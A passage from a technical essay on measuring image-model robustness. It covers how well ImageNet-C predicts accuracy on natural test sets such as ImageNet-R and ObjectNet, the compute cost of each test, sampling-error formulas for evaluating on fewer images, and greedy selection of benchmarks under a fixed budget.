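| Franca | Images alone | 84.8 | 40.0 | 60.7 |

In this small pool of models, clean accuracy is a better single predictor of the last column than ImageNet-C error, even though clean accuracy varies by only 4.5 points. Its correlation with the last column is 0.95, or 0.91 without Franca, which does worst on everything. The correlation for ImageNet-C error is −0.80, and it weakens to −0.55 without Franca.

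ImageNet-C may still predict something that clean accuracy doesn't. Its correlation with the last column, after controlling for clean accuracy, is −0.65, which is in the hoped-for direction. But with only nine models, a correlation weaker than about 0.71 could easily be chance, and some of these networks are related, so they aren't fully independent data points.

The mistakes can be large. DINOv2 has a much lower ImageNet-C error than SigLIP 2 (24.1 against 30.0), but it is 11 points less accurate on ImageNet-R and 12 points less accurate on ObjectNet. Choosing between them by ImageNet-C would give the worse model for every test set in the average, while choosing by clean accuracy would give the better one.

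Clean accuracy may be a worse substitute when models answer questions about pictures. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 14 corruptions on seven benchmarks in which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated. If that study measured robustness by how little accuracy dropped, more accurate models could still be more accurate on damaged pictures.

A larger study would also have to account for target test sets that resemble the training data. Li and colleagues cite work showing that style-based test sets overlap with LAION, so a high correlation between ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R could partly reflect which models were trained on both corrupted and stylized images. Comparing models trained on the same data would rule this out.

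## How much of ImageNet-C has to be run?

About one seventy-fifth of ImageNet-C is enough for most purposes. Testing each of the 50,000 validation photographs in one randomly chosen corrupted version, instead of all 75, gives an average accuracy with a standard error of about 0.2 points. That is small compared with the errors of several points that come from using ImageNet-C to predict accuracy on other test sets. Leaving out whole corruptions or severities is riskier, because it changes what the test measures.

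### Building costs and running costs

ImageNet-C is one of the most compute-intensive robustness tests to run, mainly because it needs so many forward passes (runs of the model on one image). It cost little to build because it reuses labelled photographs, while a natural test set needs new photographs and people to check them. That saving matters to someone who wants to build a robustness test for their own kind of images, such as X-rays, but not to someone who downloads a finished test set.

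| Test set | Forward passes | Share of ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-P | More than 15,000,000 | More than 400% |
| ImageNet-C with the four held-out corruptions | 4,750,000 | 127% |
| ImageNet-C | 3,750,000 | 100% |
| ImageNet-C̄ | 2,500,000 | 67% |
| LAION-C | 131,040 | 3.5% |
| Clean validation set | 50,000 | 1.3% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 50,000 | 1.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | 1.3% |
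| ObjectNet | At most 50,000 | 1.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 0.8% |
| ImageNet-V2, one version | 10,000 | 0.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 0.2% |
| YTBB-Robust, anchor frames | 2,530 | 0.07% |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor frames | 1,109 | 0.03% |

ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet together take at most 147,500 forward passes, or 3.9% of ImageNet-C. Adding the anchor frames of both video sets brings the total to 4.0%. These totals are upper limits because only ObjectNet photographs from the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet count. ImageNet-P would take even longer to run if Hendrycks and Dietterich had not limited it to ten kinds of change to save evaluation time.

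A network that processes 1,000 images per second takes just over an hour to run ImageNet-C and two and a half minutes to run the five natural sets. A very large network that processes 50 per second takes almost 21 hours to run ImageNet-C, which may be acceptable for one final model but not for every checkpoint of a training run. Taori and colleagues made about a billion predictions for their 204 models, but they left a few combinations untested for lack of resources and ran most of their adversarial attacks on only a tenth of the validation photographs.

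Wang and colleagues describe ImageNet-C's four held-out corruptions as a simplified validation set, but running them in full still takes a million forward passes. Using fewer images is a safer way to save compute than shrinking them, because *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* reports that results on corrupted 32-by-32-pixel images do not predict robustness on larger ones.

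### What sampling loses

The 75 versions of a photograph do not provide 75 independent pieces of evidence. If a model recognises a dog in light fog, it will probably recognise the same dog in light snow. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this. With N photographs, m versions of each and a true accuracy of p, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{Nm}\,\big(1+(m-1)\rho\big)}$$

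Here ρ is the correlation between a model's results (right or wrong) on two versions of the same photograph. Reusing photographs multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which is called the design effect. For simplicity, the formula treats all versions as equally hard.

If ρ is 0.4, an illustrative value rather than a measured one, the design effect for the full suite is 1 + 74 × 0.4 = 30.6, so the 3.75 million images carry as much information as about 123,000 independent ones. The next table gives standard errors in percentage points for several designs at an accuracy of 60%, with two other values of ρ for comparison.

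| Photographs | Versions of each | Forward passes | SE if ρ = 0.2 | SE if ρ = 0.4 | SE if ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 75 | 3,750,000 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 250,000 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 5,000 | 75 | 375,000 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| 50,000 | 1 | 50,000 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Running 5,000 photographs in all 75 versions takes 7.5 times as much compute as running 50,000 photographs in one version each, and at ρ = 0.4 it has twice the error. It would be more precise only if ρ were below about 0.09. Using as many different photographs as possible, with few versions of each, is therefore better. Mintun and colleagues made a similar choice when they built ImageNet-C̄. For small CIFAR-10 pictures they combined 100 images with 100 corruptions, but for the more varied ImageNet photographs they drew 10,000 images and corruptions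 jointly.

These standard errors treat the photographs as a sample of all the photographs one might have tested. The error is different for someone who only wants to reproduce the score of a full run. At ρ = 0.4, the score from testing one random version of every photograph would typically differ from the full run's score by 0.17 points, and the score from testing 5,000 photographs in all 75 versions would typically differ by 0.42.

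Anyone who has run several versions of each photograph can estimate the error without knowing ρ. They calculate the share of each photograph's versions that the model got right, then divide the standard deviation of these shares by the square root of the number of photographs. In the illustration, the standard deviation is about 31 points, and 31/√5,000 gives the 0.44 in the table.

To draw the small sample, one can shuffle the photographs within each class and assign the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in rotation. Each combination then gets 666 or 667 photographs, and no corruption falls mostly on easy classes. Models that adapt to the test images need photographs with the same combination grouped together.

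Researchers already use samples like these. *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (2016), which predates ImageNet-C, used 10,000 of the 50,000 validation photographs, ten from each class, to save time. With that many photographs, each accuracy measured at one level of distortion would have a standard error of at most half a percentage point.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models on 100,000 randomly drawn corrupted images at each severity, covering 19 corruptions. This appears to total about 500,000 images per model, roughly a tenth of the full 19-corruption suite. They write that this keeps the results statistically valid, and the formula supports that claim. At 60% accuracy and ρ = 0.4, the standard error is about 0.2 points at each severity and 0.15 points over all five. The error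 on their main measure is somewhat larger, because it counts only photographs that the model classified correctly before they were corrupted.

Whether an error of 0.22 points is acceptable depends on how the score will be used. In the earlier six-model example, a straight-line prediction of accuracy on three other test sets from ImageNet-C error was typically off by 3.3 points. Sampling one version per photograph would increase that by about 0.01 points, and using only 5,000 forward passes in total would raise it to about 3.4. When ImageNet-C is used as a proxy, most of the error comes from the imperfect relation between the test sets, and running more corrupted images does not reduce that part.

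### Comparing two models

The difference between two models has a smaller error if both classify exactly the same images. Photographs that both get right or both get wrong then cancel out, and only those that one model gets right and the other gets wrong matter. If b is the share of images that only model A gets right and c the share that only model B gets right, the difference in accuracy is b − c, and over n different photographs its standard error is

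$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose model A has an accuracy of 61% and model B 60%, with only A right on 8% of the images and only B right on 7%. If both models are run on the same 50,000 images, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is 0.17 points. If each model had its own independent sample of 50,000, the standard error would be 0.31 points, and each sample would need about three times as many images to match the paired precision.

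The one-point gap is almost six paired standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to sampling. Under the same assumptions, a one-point gap would equal two standard errors with 6,000 images, and a half-point gap would do so with about 24,000.

The pairing works fully only if both models are tested on the same photograph with the same corruption and the same random noise. An evaluator should therefore choose the corrupted versions once, save the list and the random seeds, and reuse them for every model.

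### Mean corruption error

The mean corruption error (mCE) needs more care than a plain average because the division by AlexNet's errors also scales the sampling errors. If A_c is AlexNet's average error on corruption c and E_c is the model's, its standard error is

$$\text{SE(mCE)} = \frac{1}{15}\sqrt{\sum_{c=1}^{15}\left(\frac{\text{SE}(E_c)}{A_c}\right)^2}$$

when each corruption has its own photographs. A sample of 50,000 gives each corruption about 3,333 photographs. If the model's error is 40% throughout, each E_c has a standard error of 0.85 points. Dividing by AlexNet's 56.5% error on brightness turns this into 1.5 points of corruption error, while on impulse noise, where AlexNet's error is 92.3%, it becomes 0.9. The mCE itself has a standard error of 0.29 points, which is still small.

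With only 5,000 photographs, the standard error of the mCE rises to 0.9 points, and that of the brightness score is 4.8 points. This is enough for a rough overall score but not to identify reliably which corruptions a model handles badly. Someone interested in one corruption, perhaps because their camera often produces it, should test that corruption on more photographs and weight the results so that the extra photographs do not increase its share of the average.

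Each corruption also needs equal numbers of images at all five severities, because AlexNet's figures average over them. Accuracy can differ greatly between severities. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues tested an ordinary Inception network whose accuracy fell from 68% at the mildest contrast change to 10% at the most severe. If a quarter of the contrast images had the highest severity, instead of a fifth, the network's average accuracy on contrast would be 2.2 points lower.

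### Fewer corruptions or severities

A random sample of photographs from all 75 versions estimates the same quantity as the full suite, but a test that leaves out some corruptions or severities estimates a different one, however many photographs it uses. Such a test can still be useful if it ranks models in the same order as the full suite does, and published results give some indirect evidence about whether it does.

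For ordinary networks that differ widely in quality, even one corruption gives almost the same ranking as the full benchmark. Hendrycks and Dietterich give separate scores on all 15 corruptions for seven networks, from AlexNet to ResNet-50. Comparing each of the 21 pairs of networks on each corruption gives 315 comparisons, of which 300 agree with the order by mCE, 10 disagree and 5 are ties. Pixelation is the worst, with three reversed pairs. But clean error alone orders 19 of the 21 pairs as mCE does. The networks' mCEs range from 77 to 104, so nearly any reasonable test could separate most of them.

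The choice of corruptions matters much more when networks have had special training. Ford and colleagues compared the ordinary Inception network with one trained on Gaussian noise, computing the corruptions in memory. The noise-trained network was 27 points more accurate under Gaussian noise but 6 points less accurate in fog. If a subset includes only one of these corruptions, the networks' ranking could depend on which one. One also cannot tell by looking which corruptions are interchangeable. Shen, Hu and colleagues found that people coped about equally well with Gaussian and uniform noise, but most networks did better with uniform noise (*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, 2024).

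*SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a network's internal representation of an image, uses only a small part of ImageNet-C. It leaves out the highest severity because the corruption often hides the object, and it runs its downstream tasks on Gaussian and shot noise, which lowered accuracy consistently across networks. Those two noises suit a study that needs a reliable drop in accuracy, but they would be a poor basis for ranking models because they test much the same thing.

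The results of Zimmerli and colleagues allow a small check on severities. The paper gives figures at each severity for four versions of CLIP trained on different data and two versions of BEiTv2, a transformer pretrained without labels. The table shows the percentage of originally correct answers that each model lost, so lower is better.

| Model | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
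|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, EVA02 | 5.4 | 9.4 | 13.2 | 19.4 | 29.6 |
| BEiTv2, ImageNet-21K added | 6.6 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 20.7 | 31.1 |
| BEiTv2, ordinary ImageNet only | 7.7 | 12.1 | 17.4 | 24.6 | 36.2 |
| CLIP, DFN-2B | 6.7 | 13.5 | 19.3 | 28.7 | 41.6 |
| CLIP, MetaCLIP full | 8.5 | 16.1 | 22.0 | 32.4 | 45.5 |
| CLIP, MetaCLIP 400M | 10.4 | 18.7 | 25.8 | 37.9 | 51.6 |

The six models rank in the same order at severities 2 to 5, and only one of the 15 pairs swaps at severity 1. The gap between the best and worst models grows from 5 points to 22, so severe corruption separates these models more clearly. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) tested a large collection of small networks on corrupted CIFAR images and also found that, for most corruptions, the gap between the average and best networks widened with severity. But six models are too few to show that one severity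 can replace five, and averages over 19 corruptions can hide changes in order on individual corruptions.

There is little reason to risk testing at only one severity. Running all 15 corruptions at one severity on every photograph takes 750,000 forward passes. Running one random version of each photograph takes 50,000 and includes every corruption and severity. Sampling evenly across corruptions and severities does keep any imbalance in ImageNet-C itself, such as the greater weight on blur than on brightness that Laugros and colleagues found.

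### Continuous corruption levels

ImageNet-C's five severities also leave gaps. Shen and colleagues measured how much each corruption changes the visible content of a picture, using an image-quality score called visual information fidelity (VIF). For an original image x and a corrupted image x′, they define the visual change as

$$\Delta_v(x,x') = \max\big(0,\ 1-\text{VIF}(x,x')\big)$$

This measure is 0 for an undamaged picture and 1 when no visual information is left. The same setting can change some pictures more than others. For example, brightening may make the object in a dark photograph easier to see but wash it out in a pale one.

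The researchers divided the range from 0 to 1 into 40 equal intervals and counted an interval as covered if it contained at least 20 images. They compared nine of ImageNet-C's corruptions, including a held-out one, with new test sets whose corruption strengths they drew at random from a continuous range.

| Corruption | Range covered by ImageNet-C | Range covered by the new set |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59% | 100% |
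| Gaussian blur | 56% | 97% |
| Defocus blur | 54% | 92% |
| Shot noise | 46% | 59% |
| Frost | 44% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 44% | 87% |
| Impulse noise | 39% | 64% |
| Motion blur | 33% | 97% |
| Frosted glass blur | 33% | 95% |

The new sets cover more of the range with 50,000 images per corruption instead of 250,000. To score a model, Shen and colleagues fit a smooth curve of accuracy against visual change and take its average height. Every level of change then counts equally, regardless of how many test images fall at that level.

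The two methods can rank models differently. Under Gaussian noise, a network trained only on stylized images had higher accuracy on ImageNet-C than one trained on stylized and ordinary images and then fine-tuned on ordinary ones, but the second network did better on the continuous test. Shen and colleagues attribute this to ImageNet-C having almost no Gaussian noise images with a visual change below 0.5, so mild noise has little effect on the score.

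This is a good reason to vary the strength of a corruption continuously when building a new test, but weaker evidence that existing ImageNet-C rankings are wrong. The reversal concerns one corruption and may disappear in an average over all of them. Counting all levels of change equally is also a choice, and if a camera produces mostly mild noise, mild noise should count for more. VIF works only for damage to pixels, so the method does not extend to geometric changes such as elastic distortion.

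### Stored files and corruptions computed in memory

Someone who samples ImageNet-C can use the published files or apply the corruptions in memory while the test runs. The second option avoids storing millions of images, and Taori and colleagues wrote fast GPU versions of most of the corruptions for this purpose. But the published files are JPEG-compressed, and this compression can affect scores far more than sampling does.

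Ford and colleagues measured this with their two Inception networks. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five severities.

| Corruption | Ordinary, in memory | Trained on noise, in memory | Ordinary, published files | Trained on noise, published files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 | 67.5 | 36.6 | 40.3 |
| Defocus blur | 40.3 | 43.4 | 31.1 | 32.9 |
| Frosted glass blur | 26.4 | 39.4 | 19.3 | 29.8 |
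| Fog | 60.0 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 52.3 |
| Contrast | 45.2 | 39.0 | 35.9 | 35.8 |

Under Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network leads by 27 points when images are corrupted in memory but by less than 4 on the published files. At the highest severity, its accuracy falls from 57% in memory to 10% on the files. Under fog and low contrast, the ordinary network leads by 6 points in memory, but the two networks are practically tied on the files. The ordinary network is ahead at all five severities of both corruptions in memory but slightly behind at the three mildest on the files, so the storage format changes which network wins in 6 of these 10 settings.

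Ford and colleagues attribute the difference to compression artefacts that people can hardly see. In one example, the noise-trained network labelled a noisy picture "space shuttle" with 99% confidence before compression and "submarine" with 52% confidence afterwards. Image size may also contribute, because Inception networks usually take larger pictures than the standard ImageNet-C files. However, ImageNet-C also has an Inception-sized edition. CIFAR-10-C does not have the compression problem because its pictures are uncompressed arrays.

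A sample from the published files is better for comparing with published scores. Corruptions computed in memory are fine for comparing one's own models, as long as every model gets the same images. Calculating an mCE also requires AlexNet errors measured on images prepared the same way. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have prepared ImageNet-C in slightly different ways, and takes both its AlexNet errors and its preparation method from the frequency study by Yin and colleagues.

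## Which other tests add most for their cost?

ImageNet-R and ObjectNet are probably the best tests to add to clean accuracy and a small sample of ImageNet-C. Both take little compute, and they cover changes of style and viewpoint that ImageNet-C's corruptions mostly leave out. A test that predicts well on its own can still waste compute if it adds little to the tests already run.

### The value of a second test

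Let r₁ and r₂ be the correlations of the first and second test with the target average, and r₁₂ the correlation between the two tests. A linear fit on both tests explains this share of the variation in the target:

$$R^2 = \frac{r_1^2 + r_2^2 - 2\,r_1 r_2 r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}^2}$$

In a hypothetical example, ImageNet-C correlates at 0.70 with the target average, so alone it explains 0.70² = 0.49 of the variation. The table shows four tests one might add.

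| Second test | Correlation with the target | Correlation with ImageNet-C | R² with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near copy of ImageNet-C | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Different and fairly good | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Different and weak | 0.30 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Unrelated to everything | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |

The near copy has the highest correlation with the target but adds almost nothing. To see why, one can write the gain in R² from the second test as

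$$\frac{(r_2 - r_1 r_{12})^2}{1 - r_{12}^2}$$

The product r₁r₁₂ is the correlation an added test would have with the target if it only repeated what ImageNet-C measures. For the near copy, the product is 0.665, barely below the actual correlation of 0.68. For the second test in the table, it is 0.21, far below the actual 0.60. Adding that test to ImageNet-C cuts the typical prediction error from 71% to 59% of the error from guessing the average for every model.

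The last row shows why a low correlation with ImageNet-C is not enough. A test can differ from the others because it measures something new and relevant, because it measures something irrelevant, or because its scores are mostly noise. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, makes the same point about language-model benchmarks. Selection rules that look for the most novel benchmark tend to pick outliers, which help to predict nothing but themselves. Smola instead judges a set A of k tests, out of N, by how well it predicts the tests that nobody has run:

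$$R^2(A) = \frac{1}{N-k}\sum_{j \notin A} R^2(j \mid A)$$

Here R²(j | A) is the share of the variation in scores on test j that a linear fit on the tests in A explains. With one target and two tests, it reduces to the formula above.

### Twelve networks on five cheap tests

*Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve ResNet-50s trained on unlabelled ImageNet pictures by different methods. "Lottery" refers to the worry that a method may lead on one benchmark partly by luck. The researchers added a linear classifier, trained with labels, to each network and tested it on the validation set and five variants. The table shows five of the twelve, each named after its training method.

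| Network | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 75.1 | 61.4 | 18.9 | 19.2 | 2.3 |
| SwAV | 75.0 | 61.3 | 18.7 | 19.3 | 2.4 |
| MoCo | 74.4 | 61.1 | 24.4 | 26.1 | 1.8 |
| BYOL | 73.1 | 59.7 | 20.6 | 21.4 | 1.6 |
| OBoW | 72.8 | 59.8 | 18.9 | 19.7 | 3.3 |

Across the twelve models, clean accuracy correlates at 0.99 with accuracy on ImageNet-V2, but only at about 0.6 with accuracy on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. Someone choosing by clean accuracy would pick DINO. MoCo is 0.7 points less accurate than DINO on clean images, but 5.5 points more accurate on ImageNet-R and 6.9 points more accurate on ImageNet-Sketch.

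ImageNet-V2 would not have shown this. The networks' scores on it typically differ by 0.45 points from those predicted by a straight-line fit on clean accuracy, and the sampling error of one score on 10,000 photographs is about 0.5 points. Most of what ImageNet-V2 seems to add here could be noise. On ImageNet-R the typical difference is 1.8 points and the sampling error is about 0.2, so ImageNet-R measures something that clean accuracy misses.

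The fifth variant, ReaL, replaces the validation set's labels with more careful ones and accepts several answers for some images. It needs no extra forward passes because it can reuse the predictions already made to measure clean accuracy. But ReaL accuracy correlates with clean accuracy at 0.99, so it would rarely change a choice between models.

These figures are a reason to rank ImageNet-V2 below the three other tests, but not to run all three. Calculated from the published scores, the correlation between ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch is more than 0.99 in this pool, so running the second adds almost nothing to the first. ImageNet-R takes fewer resources to run.

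ImageNet-A correlates with ImageNet-R at only 0.25, but this is weak evidence of how distinctive ImageNet-A would be with stronger or more varied models. All twelve networks tested are ResNet-50s, and they score between 1.1% and 3.3% on ImageNet-A because the filter used to build it removed nearly every image they could classify correctly.

ImageNet-A can still affect an overall ranking. When Ozbulak and colleagues combined the five variants, OBoW ranked seventh in an average weighted by the number of images but first in a geometric mean, where a proportional gain counts equally on every test. It ranked first because its 3.3% on ImageNet-A is twice the score of most of the others. It therefore helps to decide how to calculate an average before selecting tests to predict it.

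The study covered only twelve networks of one design. It also left out ImageNet-C, so it shows what the cheap tests add to clean accuracy but not what they add to ImageNet-C. Hesse and colleagues' comparison of vision-language models with 24 ordinary counterparts gives some evidence on that. Relative to clean accuracy, the vision-language models average almost the same as the ordinary ones on ImageNet-C (0.60 against 0.62) but far more on the out-of-domain sets (1.00 against 0.56). A test such as ImageNet-R therefore adds a great deal to ImageNet-C if the candidates include both types, but may add much less if all of them are ordinary networks.

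### Selecting tests step by step

With scores for enough models on all the tests, one can estimate how much each test adds. Greedy selection starts with the tests one already has, such as clean accuracy, and repeatedly adds the test that most improves the prediction of the target, until the gains become too small to matter. When some tests need more computation than others, one divides each gain by the number of forward passes. Smola compared selection methods on MMLU, a knowledge test with 57 subjects of very different sizes. Using only 1% of the questions, selecting subjects by gain per question reached an R² of 0.84 on new models, compared with 0.71 for random selection and 0.37 for selection that ignored the number of questions.

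The improvement from adding a test has to be measured on models left out of the fit, because adding a test never makes a fit worse on the models it was fitted to. Leave-one-out regression fits on all models but one, predicts the score of the model left out, and repeats this for every model. For the twelve self-supervised networks, a line predicting ImageNet-R scores from clean accuracy explains 45% of the variation when fitted to all twelve, but 19% when each network's score is predicted from the other eleven.

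*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, by Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), applies a related rule to the questions within language-model benchmarks. At each step, the rule picks the question with the highest ratio of relevance to redundancy. Relevance is how informative a question's result is about the full score, and redundancy is how much that result overlaps, on average, with those of the questions already picked. With results from 30 earlier models, this rule predicted full scores better than the competing methods, but it did poorly with results from very few models.

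In a recent robotics study, *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026) collected the scores of 51 models on 12 benchmarks of spatial understanding, with tasks such as pointing to a free space on a table or judging which object is closer. They used leave-one-out regression to predict scores on each whole benchmark from scores on the other eleven. R² ranged from 0.73 for Where2Place, a pointing test, to 0.32 for RealWorldQA, which asks questions about everyday scenes.

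Then they selected tests greedily by the utility

$$U(b \mid S) = g(b)\,\big(1 - R^2(b \mid S)\big)$$

where S is the set already chosen and g(b) is the Gini coefficient of the scores on test b, which is 0 if all models score the same and grows as scores differ more relative to their mean. The first four tests chosen hold 78.5% of the total utility of all twelve. Where2Place has the second-highest g, 0.265, but the procedure passes over it three times. It had already chosen RefSpatial-Bench, another pointing test, whose ranking of the models correlates with Where2Place's at 0.86. By the fifth step, the chosen tests explain 78% of the variation on Where2Place, which leaves it a utility of only 0.058.

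Redundant tests also distort average scores. When Navasardyan and Davtyan merged the two pairs of near-duplicate tests, 22 of the 51 models moved by three or more places in the ranking by average score. An average over ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet has the same weakness, because it counts style twice and viewpoint once.

However, the utility formula is a poor way to find a proxy. It favours tests that the tests already chosen cannot predict, even if they don't help to predict anything else, which is the fault Smola describes. The 78.5% is therefore not the share of the other scores that the four tests can predict. The Gini coefficient is also a problem because it is large whenever the average score is small. For the twelve self-supervised networks, it is 0.18 on ImageNet-A, 0.06 on ImageNet-R and 0.02 on clean images, so the formula would pick ImageNet-A first, although every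 network fails on almost all of it.

Navasardyan and Davtyan warn that a test can be hard to predict because it is noisy. RealWorldQA has 765 questions, and sampling error accounts for only about 4% of the variation between models, so the limited number of questions is not the main reason it is hard to predict. The scores come from different sources, and differences in how those sources prompt and score the models could account for more of the variation.

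### Too few models

The audit's later steps also show that a fit with many tests and few models can overstate how much the tests explain. At the eleventh step, ten tests appear to explain 95% of the variation on ERQA, a test of planning for robots, but that fit uses only 27 models. In the leave-one-out regression, eleven tests explain 71%. For EmbSpatial, a test of spatial relations between objects, the two figures are 82% and 46%. The two analyses also use different models and types of regression, so overfitting may not explain the whole gap.

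If a fit over n models already includes k tests, adding a useless test explains on average 1/(n − k − 1) of the remaining variation by chance. With nine models, as in the *DINOv3* comparison, and two tests already included, that is one sixth. Picking the best of several candidates makes the apparent gain larger. A computer can compare all 1,023 combinations of ten candidate tests in seconds, so the analysis is limited by the number of models rather than by computing time.

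Smola found an extreme gap between expected and actual prediction accuracy in a table of 83 language models and 49 benchmarks, with only a third of the scores filled in. Based on the estimated correlations, the five selected benchmarks were expected to predict the others with an R² of 0.76. On models left out of the fit, the actual R² was −0.09, slightly worse than guessing the average, and no selection method did significantly better than choosing benchmarks at random. On the complete table of 5,452 models for MMLU, the expected and actual R² were both 0.92.

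A simpler rule is safer when few models are available. For each test left out of a candidate set, one takes its highest correlation with any single test in the set, then chooses the set with the largest sum of these correlations. This requires only pairwise correlations. In Smola's comparisons, the rule predicted almost as well as the full regression. Greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible sum.

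Fitting on more models does not help much if they differ from the ones a reader wants to compare. Smola found that predictions were usually worse for a family of models left out of the fit. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* tested 11 methods of predicting full scores from a subset of questions, and all of them did markedly worse on models stronger than the ones used for fitting. A selection of tests based on the convolutional networks of 2021 is therefore a weak guide to the large pretrained models of 2026.

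Benchmark scores can be predicted well from a good enough table of known scores. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) predicted the published scores of 84 language models on 133 benchmarks. The median error was 3.93 points using five chosen benchmarks and only slightly higher, 4.55, using five cheaper ones. But an error of four points is too large for choosing between models with close scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also caution that a predicted score cannot show where a model fails or whether it has seen the test data.

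### Three budgets

Nobody appears to have run such a selection on the full set of ImageNet tests, so the choices below are judgements based on the correlations and prices already given. The budgets are per model and assume clean accuracy is already known. Measuring it would use up the smallest budget.

| Forward passes | Screening many models | Choosing between two close models | Checking a known condition |
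|---|---|---|---|
| About 50,000 | 15,000 images each from ImageNet-R, ObjectNet and ImageNet-C, and the anchor frames of both video sets | All of ImageNet-R and 15,000 images from ObjectNet | 50,000 photographs with the relevant corruption, or labelled photographs from the place of use |
| About 150,000 | ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet in full, and one random ImageNet-C version of each validation photograph | The same tests and images for both models | 50,000 images of the condition, a 50,000-image sample of ImageNet-C, all of ImageNet-R and 15,000 images from ObjectNet |
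| About 4 million | Test about 27 models with the middle budget instead | All of ImageNet-C and the five natural sets | More strengths and combinations of the corruption |

For screening, several small samples are better than one large test, because a score on 15,000 images has a standard error of only about 0.4 points. With 150,000 passes, one could run all five natural sets and would not need a proxy for their average. In the table, a sample of ImageNet-C that takes the same number of passes replaces ImageNet-Sketch, because ImageNet-R probably covers most of what ImageNet-Sketch would show.

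A sample reused for every model can happen to be a bad one. *HoloCosm* (2026) repeated random selection with ten different seeds on three benchmarks and found that individual samples varied considerably in quality, even when random sampling did well on average. The few models that pass the screening are worth retesting on a new sample, because the leading model's lead is probably partly due to luck, and a new sample removes that advantage.

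Comparing two models with similar accuracy takes more images per test. If exactly one of the two is right on 15% of the images, two standard errors of the accuracy gap are about 0.6 points with 15,000 images and about 0.45 points with 30,000. When the models lead on different tests, the choice depends on which shift matters more to the user, and running more images will not settle it. If one model's training included distortions that resemble ImageNet-C's, a sample of ImageNet-C̄ is a fairer comparison than a sample of ImageNet-C.

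Running all of ImageNet-C and the five natural sets takes at most 3,897,500 passes. This makes sense for a final model whose score must be comparable with published ones, or for someone who wants precise results on each corruption. For choosing between two models, the sampling error is only slightly smaller than with the middle budget. Testing 27 models with the same compute is more useful to someone who is still choosing, and would give enough results for a cautious leave-one-out regression on one or two tests.

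For a known condition, the best test is the one closest to it. If a camera often produces motion blur, the evaluator can apply realistic blur to 50,000 photographs and ignore the other corruptions at first. The middle budget includes other tests because a model that copes well with one kind of damage may do worse on another, as the noise-trained networks did in fog. For a new country or an unusual viewpoint, the evaluator needs real photographs. With 2,000 labelled photographs, a measured accuracy of about 60% has a standard error of 1.1 points, so the main expense is collecting and labelling them, not running the model.
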